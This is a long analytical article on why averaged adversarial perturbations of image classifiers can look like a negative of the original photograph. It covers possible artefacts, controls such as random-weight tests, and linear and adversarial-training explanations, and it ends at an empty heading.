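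Menn and colleagues tried the one-pixel attack on only ten photographs because each took about 80 hours. Each attack changed three pixels, so ten attacks on each of 270 networks could alter at most 8,100 pixels, or about 16% of a 224-by-224 image. The result is more like a drawing made of dots than an ordinary difference image. Menn and colleagues reported the masking effect for both attacks. They judged this by eye and on few photographs, but it is still good evidence that the resemblance is not limited to gradient-based attacks.

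Perturbations from different attacks were also more similar after averaging. Menn and colleagues compared BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool perturbations of the same photograph, counting only the pixels on the object. They used cosine similarity, which ignores the perturbations' overall strength and is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. The average similarity between attacks was 0.13 to 0.31 for single-network perturbations, 0.40 to 0.58 for averages without added noise, and 0.43 to 0.64 for averages with noise.

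All three attacks used the same networks, so their perturbations would be somewhat similar even if different networks had nothing in common. But in that case, averaging across networks would leave the cosine at its single-network level, because the part that two attacks on one network share would shrink as fast as the rest of the perturbation. The increase therefore suggests that different networks' perturbations have a common component. It doesn't show what that component looks like, so the recognition tests are still necessary.

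### Why a faint pattern becomes visible

Suppose every perturbation contains the same copy of the object with a strength of 1, hidden by random noise with a strength of 50. Averaging leaves the copy at 1 but shrinks the noise, because positive and negative noise values partly cancel. If the noise is independent from one perturbation to the next, its strength is divided by the square root of the number of perturbations averaged.

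| Independent perturbations | Strength of the copy | Remaining noise | Copy divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 270 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 2,700 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 27,000 | 1 | 0.30 | 3.3 |

If all 2,700 perturbations were independent, the copy of the original object would be about as strong as the noise in their average. But they may not be independent, because each network processes ten noisy versions of the same photograph, and any quirk of that network may affect all ten. If the extra versions added no independent information, there would be only 270 independent perturbations, one per network, and the copy would be about a third as strong as the noise.

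The true ratio is probably somewhere in between. If half of the noise's variance is specific to the network and half changes with each noisy copy, the ratio is about 0.44. The 270 networks may not be fully independent either. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) points out that networks with the same design can have highly correlated gradients, and a collection this large is likely to include many networks with similar designs.

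People may still see the object when the ratio is below 1, because the ratio describes individual pixels. An object covers thousands of pixels, and the eye combines neighbouring ones much as averaging combines perturbations.

The 2% is only an illustration, but *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) measured how much different networks have in common. It compared the gradients of five ImageNet networks for the same images. The average cosine was between 0.01 and 0.04 for every pair, and about 0.02 across all ten pairs. The three ResNet networks were slightly more alike than the others. The paper describes the gradients as almost orthogonal, meaning nearly unrelated.

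A cosine of 0.02 represents a stronger shared pattern than the one in the example. If two gradients consist of a shared pattern plus unrelated noise, the cosine is the shared pattern's fraction of the squared length. The pattern's length is then the square root of 0.02, or about 14% of the gradient's length. After averaging over 270 networks, the pattern would be more than twice as strong as the remaining noise, which would explain why objects appeared even without noisy copies. This calculation assumes that perturbations share as much as gradients do. Part of what they share may also be something other than the object, such as the streaks that Menn and Lee noticed.

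### What the average implies about one perturbation

Menn and colleagues concluded that recognisable features are inherent in adversarial perturbations. This must be right in the sense that an average can only contain what was in the perturbations averaged, but not every perturbation has to contain the object. If 27 of the 270 networks produced copies at 20% of the noise level and the rest produced none, the average copy would be as strong as if all 270 had produced copies at 2%. Comparing each network's perturbation with the average of all the others would distinguish these cases.

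Menn and Lee attacked a single CIFAR-10 network with BIM, using between 5 and 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The outlines became steadily clearer as the number of copies grew, but even with 1,000 copies they were less complete than those from 66 networks with 20 copies each, a total of 1,320 perturbations. Since the totals are similar, the improvement must come mainly from using different networks. This fits the idea that each network has learned only some of an object's features, but it could also mean that each network adds noise that averaging more copies can't remove.

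Using noisy copies makes the result harder to interpret, because averaging a network's gradient over many noisy images gives the gradient of a smoothed version of the network, whose class scores are averages over those images. An outline in the average may therefore reflect the smoothed network more than the perturbation of the clean photograph. When Menn and Lee increased the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to as much as 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, the shapes became less clear and grid-like patterns appeared. The ImageNet averages without added noise avoid this problem, but they combine different networks.

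Averaging also exaggerates how much of a perturbation concerns the original object. The perturbations are all made for the same photograph, so any features of that object can add up. The wrong answers differ from network to network, so features of those other classes tend to cancel. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that when an untargeted attack on VGG-16 also fooled other networks, any two networks gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 35% of the cases where both were wrong. A single perturbation may therefore contain strong features of a chameleon or an orange that disappear from the average, while the faint features of the frog remain.

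Whether one perturbation contains the original object depends on what "contain" means. A perturbation containing a copy at 2% of the noise level would have a cosine of about 0.02 with the reversed object, while two unrelated random patterns with 150,528 independent values typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude. A computer that already had the object's pattern could therefore detect the copy, but a person who saw only the difference image could not. For photographs, the evidence supports a recognisable copy in the average of many perturbations and at most a statistical trace in an ordinary single-network perturbation. Handwritten digits are an exception, since networks could sometimes recognise them without averaging.

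### Later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the human recognition test by late 2026. The closest later work is *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2024), in which Liu, Chen and colleagues used up to 64 ImageNet classifiers to run targeted attacks towards five classes, including "cat" and "ship". They found that the perturbations looked more meaningful as they added networks, but supported this with pictures, not a recognition test. They also adjusted one perturbation against all the networks together rather than averaging separate perturbations. The results support the idea that combining networks brings out visible structure, but not the claim that this structure is a negative of the original object.

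Liu and colleagues also reported that when they averaged the gradients of up to 30 networks during an ordinary iterative attack, the gradients increasingly cancelled and the average eventually shrank towards zero. This seems to contradict the masking effect. They suggested that the gradients of normally trained networks have random directions and lack meaning. To avoid the cancellation, they used methods that favour directions the networks share, which may itself have made their perturbations look more meaningful.

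The two findings are compatible if the shared part is small. With an average cosine of 0.02 between networks, averaging 30 gradients of equal length would leave about 23% of that length, and averaging 270 would leave about 15%. Liu and colleagues measured after ten steps of the attack, when the perturbation may already have used up much of what the networks shared. An attacker who needs a large change in one direction will see the small remainder as a failure. Menn and colleagues amplified the remainder to the contrast of an ordinary photograph, so its weakness didn't matter.

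## What else can make a difference image resemble the original?

A difference image can also contain a faint copy of the object for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as the limit on pixel values or a mismatch between two image files. Averaging and amplifying the perturbations can make this copy visible.

### Clipping

Clipping is the only such artefact that Menn and colleagues demonstrated. They averaged BIM perturbations for a photograph of a lemon, with and without clipping each adversarial image first. The clipped version had brighter colours and contours closer to the lemon's, so they did not use clipping in their main experiments.

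Clipping can make a difference image resemble the original even without an attack. Suppose a program changes each pixel value at random by +0.02 or −0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, and then clips the result to that range. A white pixel can't become brighter, so its value either stays the same or falls by 0.02.

| Original pixel value | Change after adding 0.02 | Change after subtracting 0.02 | Average change |
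|---|---|---|---|
| White (1.00) | 0 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Nearly white (0.99) | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Mid-grey (0.50) | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Black (0.00) | +0.02 | 0 | +0.01 |

The average is negative where the photograph was white and positive where it was black, so random noise alone has produced a faint negative of the photograph. Only pixels within 0.02 of either limit contribute to it. On those pixels, the copy has 50% of the strength of the noise, compared with the 2% assumed in the earlier illustration of averaging. Averaging 2,700 independent noise patterns would leave noise of about 0.0004 on a grey pixel, and the average on a white pixel would differ from that on a grey one by about 26 times as much.

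A lemon shows the effect well because clipping acts on each colour channel separately. A bright yellow pixel has red and green values near the maximum and a blue value near the minimum. Clipping therefore lowers the average red and green and raises the average blue, so the lemon looks bluish in the difference image. Reversing the sign for display turns it yellow again.

Clipping would reveal handwritten digits even more easily, because nearly every MNIST pixel is at one limit or the other. The BIM attack on MNIST could change a pixel by up to 0.2. With clipping, random changes of that size would be 0 or −0.2 on the digit's bright strokes and 0 or +0.2 on the dark background, so the digit would be visible in a single noise pattern, without averaging. This matters because Menn and Lee saw digits in single-network perturbations. Menn and colleagues describe their MNIST experiments as following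 the ImageNet set-up except for some listed differences, and clipping isn't one of them, so those perturbations were presumably unclipped too.

Clipping can also affect the difference image when an attack starts from noisy copies of the photograph. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on ImageNet, the added noise had a standard deviation of 0.05. If a program clipped the noisy copies, a white pixel would darken by about 0.02 on average before the attack began. Subtracting the original photograph, rather than the clipped noisy copy, would then include this darkening in the perturbation.

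Researchers who need valid images can still avoid the problem by ignoring every pixel whose original value is too close to 0 or 1 for the attack to change it freely in both directions. They can also rescale the photograph's values to between 0.02 and 0.98 before an attack with a limit of 0.02, so that no values are clipped.

### Contrast changes, shifts and file handling

A contrast change copies the whole picture, not only its brightest and darkest pixels. If the altered image is x′ = ax + b, where a changes the contrast and b the brightness, then subtracting the original leaves

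d = (a − 1)x + b

This perturbation is the photograph multiplied by a small number and shifted. It is a negative if a is below 1 and a positive if a is above 1. With a = 0.98 and b = 0.01, a white pixel changes by −0.01 and a black one by +0.01, as in the clipping example, but here the perturbation also reproduces all the shades in between.

Contrast can change by accident. Programs often shift and scale pixel values before passing them to an ImageNet network, then reverse those steps to recover an image. A slightly wrong constant in the reversal changes the contrast. An error of 0.2% would change the difference between black and white by half a brightness level, too little to see in a single perturbation. But the error would be the same in all 2,700 perturbations, so averaging wouldn't remove it. For a typical photograph, the resulting copy would be about as strong as the noise that remained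 in the clipping example.

An attack may also lower the contrast because this helps to fool the network, in which case the copy does reflect the classifier. An accidental change would affect the object and the background in the same way, so a plot of each pixel's change against its original value would be a straight line. Menn and Lee's averaged perturbations don't fit this pattern, since a contrast error can't reduce a dog to its face or lengthen a bird's tail. Such an error could still add to a resemblance that has another cause.

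If the two images are misaligned, the difference image shows the original's edges. Shifting an image sideways by a small distance changes each pixel value by roughly that distance times the local slope, which is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next. If the brightness rises by 0.06 per pixel, a shift of half a pixel changes the values by 0.03. In a clear sky the slope is close to zero, so almost nothing changes. At a sharp jump from 0.2 to 0.8, the same shift can change a value by 0.3, or about 77 brightness levels. The difference image looks embossed, with the object light along one side and dark along the other. Edges that run in the direction of the shift disappear.

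A large misalignment is easy to detect if the attack limits the change to each pixel, because an attack with a limit of 0.02 can't have caused a change of 0.3. But a shift of one hundredth of a pixel would pass this check, because it would change pixel values by only 0.006 even at the sharp jump.

Resizing can also leave outlines. ImageNet photographs come in many sizes, and the programs that resize them for a network use different formulas, some of which blur the picture more than others. For example, if a program averages each pixel with its two neighbours, a row with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, with the same brightness continuing on either side, becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The differences from the original row are 0, +0.2, −0.2 and 0. The dark side of the edge is lighter and the bright side is darker, so the difference image contains a negative of the fine detail and a halo along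 the edge. The halos that Menn and Lee noticed may well come from the networks, which also contain filters that respond to edges, but they are a good reason to check how the images were resized.

JPEG compression discards fine detail within blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so subtracting an uncompressed original from a compressed adversarial image can leave traces of edges and texture, along with a grid of blocks. Researchers can detect most mistakes of this kind by running their whole procedure with the attack size set to zero, which should produce a blank difference image.

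### Attacks that follow the picture

Some attacks deliberately give the perturbation the structure of the photograph to make the changes harder to notice. In *Smooth Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) pointed out that magnifying an adversarial image can reveal the perturbation, because neighbouring pixels in a natural image tend to be similar and a perturbation disturbs this. Their attack uses Laplacian smoothing to even out the perturbation between neighbouring pixels, more strongly where those pixels look alike in the original. As a result, the perturbation varies little across a plain wall but can change abruptly where the wall ends.

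The borders between regions in a smoothed perturbation come from the photograph, and the classifier affects how much each region changes and in which direction. A figure in the journal version of *Smooth adversarial examples* shows perturbations made with a smoothed Carlini-Wagner attack on Inception-v3, an ImageNet network. The paper describes them as smooth in the same way as the original. In one example, the smoothed perturbation was larger than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner one but was still invisible in the magnified adversarial image. For display, the researchers stretched each colour channel of the perturbation separately to the full range, which exaggerates any channel that hardly changed.

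A smooth perturbation need not follow the shapes in the picture. *SmoothFool* (2019) modifies DeepFool by applying the same blurring filter everywhere, whatever the photograph contains, so its smooth patches can cross the edges of an object. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) found no established measure of smoothness for perturbations and proposes one based on how much a perturbation changes when blurred. Such a measure would not detect a resemblance, because a shapeless blob and a blurred negative of a shark could get the same score.

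A penalty that the attack tries to reduce can also make the difference image resemble the photograph. *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (Akan, Akbas and Yarman Vural, 2021) uses a total-variation penalty, which adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels of the adversarial image. Each step of the attack reduces a weighted sum of this penalty, the classifier's loss and two other terms. Reducing the penalty darkens pixels that are brighter than their neighbours and lightens those that are darker. This blurs the image slightly and leaves a negative of its edges in the difference image, as in the resizing example. The penalty would have this effect even without a classifier.

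The strength of this effect depends on the penalty's weight relative to the classifier's loss. Akan and colleagues weighted the two equally on CIFAR-10, but gave the penalty only a hundredth of the loss's weight on ImageNet. They also attacked an object detector so that it missed a car, and displayed the absolute differences multiplied by ten. If the outline of the car were visible in such an image, it could have come from the detector or from the penalty. Repeating the attack without the penalty would show which. They did make adversarial images without the penalty, but their figure of the differences doesn't include one.

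Other attacks allow larger changes in textured areas, where people are less likely to notice them. If the limit were 0.01 in a plain sky and 0.04 in a dog's fur, even random changes could be four times as strong on the dog as on the sky. A display of absolute values would then show the dog brighter than the sky. But random increases and decreases cancel when averaged, so such a limit can't explain a negative that appears when many perturbations are averaged.

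Warnecke and Rieck (2026), in *Almost for Free*, made the perturbation directly from the photograph. They passed the photograph through a small convolutional filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its neighbours, and added the result to the original. They trained each filter to fool a particular network and used it unchanged on every photograph. Filters covering 3 × 3 pixels fooled the networks on 30% to 80% of images, depending on the network.

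One filter trained against ResNet-50 has a weight of −1 in the centre, about 0.8 above, below and on either side, and about −0.5 in the corners. These weights add up to only about 0.1, so the filter responds weakly to plain surfaces but can respond strongly where neighbouring pixels differ. Warnecke and Rieck reported that the perturbations kept the structure of the photograph but not its colour, although some looked randomly distributed. The filter has nine weights for each colour channel, or 27 in total, which is far too few to describe a shark, so the shape of any shark recognised in the perturbation must have come from the photograph.

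These perturbations are also unusually strong. In Warnecke and Rieck's main comparisons, a typical change was about 25 brightness levels out of 255, about 15 times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues reported.

Warnecke and Rieck also tested an attack that involved no training. They computed an edge map of each photograph with the Sobel filter, a standard edge detector, and subtracted it from the photograph. This perturbation, a drawing of the photograph's edges, fooled all three of their networks on some images. Random noise of equal strength worked better against VGG-13, equally well against ResNet-50 and slightly worse against Inception-v3. A perturbation can therefore show the object and fool a network even if no network was involved in making it.

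### What saliency maps reveal about the problem

Researchers had a similar problem with saliency maps, which are meant to show which pixels matter to a network's answer. The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score. Most attacks also use gradients, so some findings about saliency maps apply to difference images.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. One test replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back to the first layer, and checked whether the map changed. The other trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, so it could only guess the labels of new images. If a map stays the same in these tests, it can't explain what an ordinary network has learned about the classes.

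The gradient changed substantially in both tests. SmoothGrad, the method that inspired Menn and colleagues to use noisy copies, also changed substantially in the shuffled-label test. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, produces clean drawings of the object, but it failed. Its drawing of a bird stayed almost the same even after the researchers randomised all the weights of Inception-v3.

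With two other methods, which in effect multiply the gradient by the photograph, the bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, and the absolute values in the maps still resembled those from the trained network. But the signed values lost almost all correlation with the originals as soon as the top layers were random. Difference images that show absolute values, such as Rey-de-Castro and Rabitz's and the car figure from Szegedy and colleagues, may therefore leave out the part that depends on training, because they remove the sign.

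*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that guided backpropagation can rebuild the input photograph even when the network is untrained. The simplest case in the paper has one layer of many random filters, each applied to small patches of the image, followed by random output weights. The network sets negative filter responses to zero. The filters that remain for a patch are random, but each slightly resembles the patch, because otherwise its response wouldn't have been positive. Guided backpropagation keeps only the filters with positive output weights and adds them together. Their random parts cancel, while the parts that resemble the patch add up. Repeating this for every patch approximately restores the photograph, whichever class the map is supposed to explain.

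The true gradient also includes the negative output weights, so some filters are added and others subtracted. The part that resembles the patch cancels too, and the map is random noise. Nie and colleagues also found that in a much deeper network, VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation reproduced a photograph of a cat in fine detail, while the gradient gave noise.

Ordinary attacks use the true gradient, so the result about guided backpropagation can't explain the negatives Menn and colleagues found. The result about the true gradient supports their interpretation, since it suggests that an attack on an untrained network would produce only noise.

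Even the true gradient of an untrained network can show the image's edges. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one random 3 × 3 filter across the image and adds up the positive responses. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nearby responses are positive. Across a plain surface the responses are all alike, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge the pattern of positive responses changes, and the gradient changes with it, so the map resembles an edge detector's output. A network with many random filters should produce much fainter edges, because the filters' contributions largely cancel, but averaging could make faint edges visible.

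There is another reason to expect a faint negative from untrained networks. In a network with only filters, pooling and units that pass on positive values, and no added constants, halving every pixel value halves every class score. If the leading class has a positive score, darkening the photograph lowers that score, even if the weights are random. An attack that lowers the score will therefore tend slightly towards a negative of the photograph. This tendency would be too weak to see in one perturbation, but it would have the same direction for every such network, so it might survive averaging. Most real networks add constants and rescale values between layers, so only an experiment could show how strong the effect is.

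### Controls

The most important control is therefore to give the 270 ImageNet networks random weights, attack the same photographs and average the results in the same way. Untrained networks can't reliably identify the correct class, so the attack should lower the score of whichever class each network ranks first. If the objects were as clear as before, the networks' training couldn't be responsible for them. It would also be useful to test networks trained on shuffled labels, which have learned from real photographs but not which features belong to which class.

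Such tests are now common for saliency maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests from Adebayo and colleagues to networks that locate objects, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the random-weight test on a new kind of vision transformer. Menn and colleagues reported neither test, and no other study of difference images appears to have run them.

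Putting random noise of the same strength through the same processing would reveal artefacts such as clipping. Menn and colleagues added random changes of ±0.02 to their photographs and found that noise alone didn't fool the four held-out networks, which classified 82.0% of the noisy photographs correctly on average, compared with 81.8% of the clean ones. But they didn't report averaging the noise, reversing it and asking people or networks to identify the result. Warnecke and Rieck also tested noise, but measured only how well it fooled networks. *FlyHack* (2026), which attacks a model of a fly's visual system, compares each attack with ten samples of noise of equal amplitude, but it too measures only how well the noise fools the model.

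Perturbations made for a different photograph would be an even better control than random noise, because they have the texture of real perturbations. Researchers could add perturbations made for a photograph of a shark to a photograph of a lemon, then clip, subtract, average and rescale as usual. If a lemon appeared in the difference image, it would have to come from the processing.

An edge-map baseline would show how much people can recognise from outlines alone. Viewers would see edge maps of the same 200 photographs and choose from the same 20 class names. They would probably do well, because people are good at recognising line drawings. If they also scored about 80%, the 80.7% for averaged perturbations would not be evidence that the perturbations contain more than outlines. A follow-up could remove the part of each perturbation that the photograph's brightness and edges predict, then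 test whether viewers still recognise the rest. Adebayo et al. and Nie et al. compared saliency maps with edge detectors, but Menn et al. did not report an edge-map comparison.

The viewers should also never have seen the originals. Menn and colleagues don't state whether their participants had. Memory is unlikely to explain the whole result, because VGG-16, which was trained on different photographs, scored 56% on the same perturbations. Knowing the original is a greater concern when researchers judge resemblance by eye with the original beside the perturbation, as Menn and colleagues did for the Square and one-pixel attacks.

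Menn and colleagues tested only whether viewers could name the class. A further test would also check whether viewers could match a difference image to its original photograph. One group would see only the difference image and name the object. Another would also see two photographs of sharks in different poses and choose the one the difference image came from. If viewers could match the photograph but not name the class, the difference image would contain little beyond that photograph's layout. The reverse result would mean that it contained general features of sharks.

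Averaged perturbations might well pass both parts, and so would a literal copy of the photograph made by a contrast error. To tell these apart, researchers could take a photograph showing a dog and a ball and attack it twice, once to lower the score for "dog" and once to lower the score for "ball". A copy made by a contrast error would show both objects in both difference images. If the copy depended on the class, the dog should be clearer in the first difference image and the ball in the second. Nie and colleagues ran a similar comparison on saliency maps for 10,000 ImageNet photographs, choosing two classes at random for each. The gradient maps differed much more between classes than the guided backpropagation maps did. No one appears to have published the equivalent test for averaged perturbations.

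## Why would a perturbation contain a negative of the original?

If the faint negatives in averaged perturbations aren't artefacts, they must come from the way class scores respond to changes in the pixels. An attack only has to find changes that lower one score relative to another, so it doesn't need to copy the photograph. For the simplest classifiers, the pattern of those changes doesn't depend on the particular photograph.

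### Linear classifiers and templates

A linear classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixel values, with a separate list of weights for each class. To move an image from class A to class B, an attack has to close the gap between the two scores. The perturbation with the smallest Euclidean length that does this is

d = gap × (w_B − w_A) / ‖w_B − w_A‖²

where w_A and w_B are the two lists of weights. The photograph determines the size of the gap, and therefore the length of the perturbation. The pattern is always the difference between the two lists. The table works this out for two images of three pixels each, both of which start in class A.

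| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for class A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weights for class B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First image | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Its perturbation | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second image | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Its perturbation | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |

The first image scores 10 for A and 5 for B, and the second scores 11 for A and 9 for B. Each perturbation makes the two scores equal, so a slightly larger one would change the predicted class. The third pixel is the brightest in both images, but neither perturbation changes it, because its weight is the same for both classes.

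Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, proved a similar result for a network with two linear layers, the first of which compresses the input into fewer numbers. The most effective perturbation of a given length is the difference between the two classes' weights, carried back through the first layer to the input. When they ran an ordinary iterative gradient attack on artificial data, its perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the predicted ones.

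A difference image for a linear classifier would therefore show templates, with features of class B in positive and features of class A in negative. The templates' appearance depends on training. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) cite a standard result that the weights of a linear model trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) are a weighted sum of its training images. A template for "great white shark" would then blend many photographs, with sharks in different positions. The averaged perturbations that Menn and colleagues made follow the outline of one particular shark, so fixed templates can't explain them.

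### Networks whose scores scale with the image

Most deep networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The photograph determines which units are active, and as long as the same units stay active, the network behaves like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradient. A different photograph activates different units and so has a different gradient. A deep network's perturbation can therefore follow the outline of the object in a particular photograph, which a fixed template can't do.

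The class scores of a ReLU network scale with the image, as described earlier, if the network has no bias terms, which are the constants that most networks add to their internal values. This leads to a simple relation between the gradient and the photograph. Write f for the score of the original class and g for its gradient. If every pixel becomes 1% brighter, the score rises by 1%, or 0.01 × f. The gradient must give the same answer. Each pixel value xᵢ rises by 0.01 × xᵢ, and multiplying each rise by its gradient gᵢ and adding up the results gives 0.01 × Σ gᵢxᵢ. The two must be equal, so

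Σ gᵢxᵢ = f

The left-hand side is the inner product of the gradient and the image. An attack that moves the image directly against the gradient makes a perturbation d that points in the direction of −g. The cosine similarity between this perturbation and the photograph is the inner product divided by both lengths:

cos(d, x) = −f / (‖g‖ × ‖x‖)

If the score is positive, the cosine is negative, so the perturbation contains some negative of the photograph. A 224-by-224 colour photograph with values from 0 to 1 typically has a length of around 200. If the score is 10 and the gradient has a length of 5, the cosine is −10 / (5 × 200), or −0.01. If the gradient had a length of 0.5, the cosine would be −0.1.

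Menn and colleagues explained the masking effect in terms of the same inner product, arguing that a negative of the object's features lowers it and so makes a wrong answer more likely. This argument holds in a network that scales in this way, because the inner product is the score. But a negative of the photograph is an inefficient way to lower the score. Darkening the whole photograph by 1% is a perturbation of length 2, and it lowers the score from 10 to 9.9. A perturbation of the same length directly against the gradient would lower the score by 5 × 2 = 10, to zero, if the gradient stayed the same. An efficient attack will follow the gradient, so its perturbation will look like the object only to the extent that the gradient does.

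If the gradient stays the same, the formula also links resemblance to robustness, because the further an attack has to move the image, the more its perturbation resembles a negative of that image. The perturbation that brings the score to zero has a length of f / ‖g‖, which is 2 in the first case and 20 in the second. Dividing these by the image's length of 200 gives 0.01 and 0.1, the same sizes as the cosines.

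Attacks on ordinary networks don't have to change the image much. To fool GoogLeNet, DeepFool needed perturbations averaging only 0.19% of the image's length as a vector. If GoogLeNet's scores scaled exactly with the image, those perturbations would have a cosine of about −0.002 with their photographs. Unrelated random patterns typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, so nobody would see the negative.

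The scaling relation is too weak to explain how similar different networks' gradients are. If two perturbations shared nothing except a cosine of −0.002 with the same photograph, their cosine with each other would be about 0.000004. The average cosine measured between the gradients of different ImageNet networks was about 0.02. The networks must therefore have much more in common than their response to the image's overall brightness, and the relation explains the sign of the copy better than its strength.

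### Where the scaling argument breaks down

Real networks usually have bias terms, so the score equals the inner product plus a constant that depends on which units are active. This constant can reverse the sign of the copy. If the constant is 12 and the score is 10, the inner product is −2. With the same lengths as before, the perturbation would have a cosine of +0.002 with the photograph, which is a faint positive copy.

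Normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, complicate this further. Some apply the same shift and scale to every image after training, so the shift acts as another bias term. Others divide each image's values by their own spread. If such a layer completely cancelled the effect of multiplying every pixel by the same number, the score wouldn't change, and the inner product of the gradient and the photograph would be zero.

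Attacks also usually work on the difference between two scores. The relation still holds for this difference, which is often much smaller than the score itself. If the original class scores 10, its nearest rival scores 8 and the gradient of the difference has a length of 5, the cosine is −0.002.

The sign may also change during an attack. While the original class leads, brightening the image in a scaling network widens the lead and lowers the loss, so an attack that raises the loss will tend to darken the image. Once a wrong class is well ahead, brightening widens that class's lead and raises the loss, so later steps should add a faint positive copy. Menn and colleagues ran BIM for 50 steps, probably well past the point where most networks changed their prediction, and the averages still showed negatives, so those negatives probably depend on more than scaling.

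A perturbation can also correlate strongly with a photograph without showing any of its content. Most of an image's length as a vector comes from its average brightness, if we use the earlier rounded figures for natural photographs, a mean of 115 and a spread of 60. A perturbation that darkened every pixel by the same amount would have a cosine of about −0.89 with a typical photograph, but its difference image would be a plain grey rectangle. The argument works better for networks that first subtract the average brightness of natural photographs, because scaling then applies to each pixel's departure from that average, and the negative reverses the image's contrast.

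The relation suggests why a negative might be clearest on the object. The inner product is a sum over pixels, so it splits into a part from the object and a part from the background. If a dog's face contributes 9 of a total score of 10, most of the correlation between the gradient and the photograph comes from the face. This would fit the results of Menn and colleagues, who averaged perturbations for a photograph of a dog and found mainly features of its face.

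### Adversarially trained networks

According to the formula, the negative should be stronger when the gradient is short compared with the score. Adversarial training tends to shorten the gradient, because it teaches the network to keep its answer when an attack changes the pixels slightly.

The gradients of adversarially trained networks look more like objects. Srinivas and colleagues credit Tsipras and colleagues (2019) with first observing this and describing the gradients as "significantly more human-aligned". Researchers now call them perceptually aligned gradients. They also occur in networks that average their outputs over many noisy copies of the image, and Srinivas and colleagues treat the cleaner pictures from SmoothGrad as part of the same phenomenon. The noisy copies that Menn and colleagues used may therefore make objects visible for much the same reason as adversarial training.

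Srinivas and colleagues begin their explanation with the fact that natural images are a tiny fraction of all possible images. Most combinations of pixel values look like static. Researchers often picture natural images as a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A small step along this surface leads to another plausible image, such as the same dog with slightly darker fur, while a step off the surface adds something that natural images don't contain.

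Any gradient is the sum of a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. Suppose the part along the surface has length 3 and the off-surface part has length 4, so the whole gradient has length 5. The off-surface part makes up 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, off-surface noise causes the same share of the average squared change in the score. If training shrinks the off-surface part from 4 to 1, its share falls to 10% and the gradient's length falls to about 3.2. The gradient then looks more like a change that could occur in a natural image.

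The theorem doesn't explain why training would shrink that part in particular. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that a network can become insensitive to directions off the surface without losing accuracy, because the training images don't vary in those directions. Becoming insensitive to changes along the surface would make it harder to tell the classes apart. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof of this.

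They tested the idea with ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 to different degrees of robustness. They estimated the surface of natural images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Networks with little or no robustness training were more sensitive to noise off the surface than along it. As robustness increased, sensitivity to off-surface noise fell while sensitivity to noise along the surface stayed about the same. Still stronger robustness training reduced both sensitivities and also lowered accuracy.

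The gradients looked most natural at the intermediate stage, so a shorter gradient doesn't always look more natural. This is consistent with the scaling formula, because excessive training can also lower the score, and if the score and the gradient both shrink tenfold, the cosine stays the same.

Srinivas and colleagues judged how natural a gradient looked by its similarity to the output of an image generator. That output indicates how to change an image to make it more probable. Similarity to it is evidence of natural-looking structure, but doesn't show that the gradient copies the photograph.

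Another of their experiments bears on why the object would stand out from its background. They added the letter "A", which gave no information about the digit, to images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. This agrees with their theoretical result that the best possible classifier has a gradient of zero on the parts of an image that are irrelevant to its class. A perturbation for a photograph of a dog on a lawn would then show the dog but not the lawn, if lawns are equally common in photographs of other classes.

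Menn and colleagues explain adversarially trained networks in terms of noise and incomplete features, the same two problems they tried to solve by averaging. Noise makes the gradient longer without making the network more accurate, so training that shortens the gradient should remove the noise. Such training should also spread the gradient more evenly across pixels. Suppose two pixels are equally useful and their weights must add up to 1. Weights of 1 and 0 have a Euclidean length of 1, while weights of 0.5 and 0.5 have a length of about 0.71. If one pixel is on a shark's fin and the other is on its snout, a network that relied only on the fin would learn to use both.

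The first half of this explanation is close to that of Srinivas and colleagues, if the noise is the part of the gradient that lies off the surface of natural images. The second half is a separate claim, which Srinivas and colleagues' measurements don't test. Menn and colleagues supported it with the example of a linear classifier and reported no experiments on adversarially trained networks. Such experiments would be a useful test of the whole explanation. If it is right, a negative of the object should appear in a perturbation from a single adversarially trained network, without averaging.

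### Directions that training leaves unconstrained

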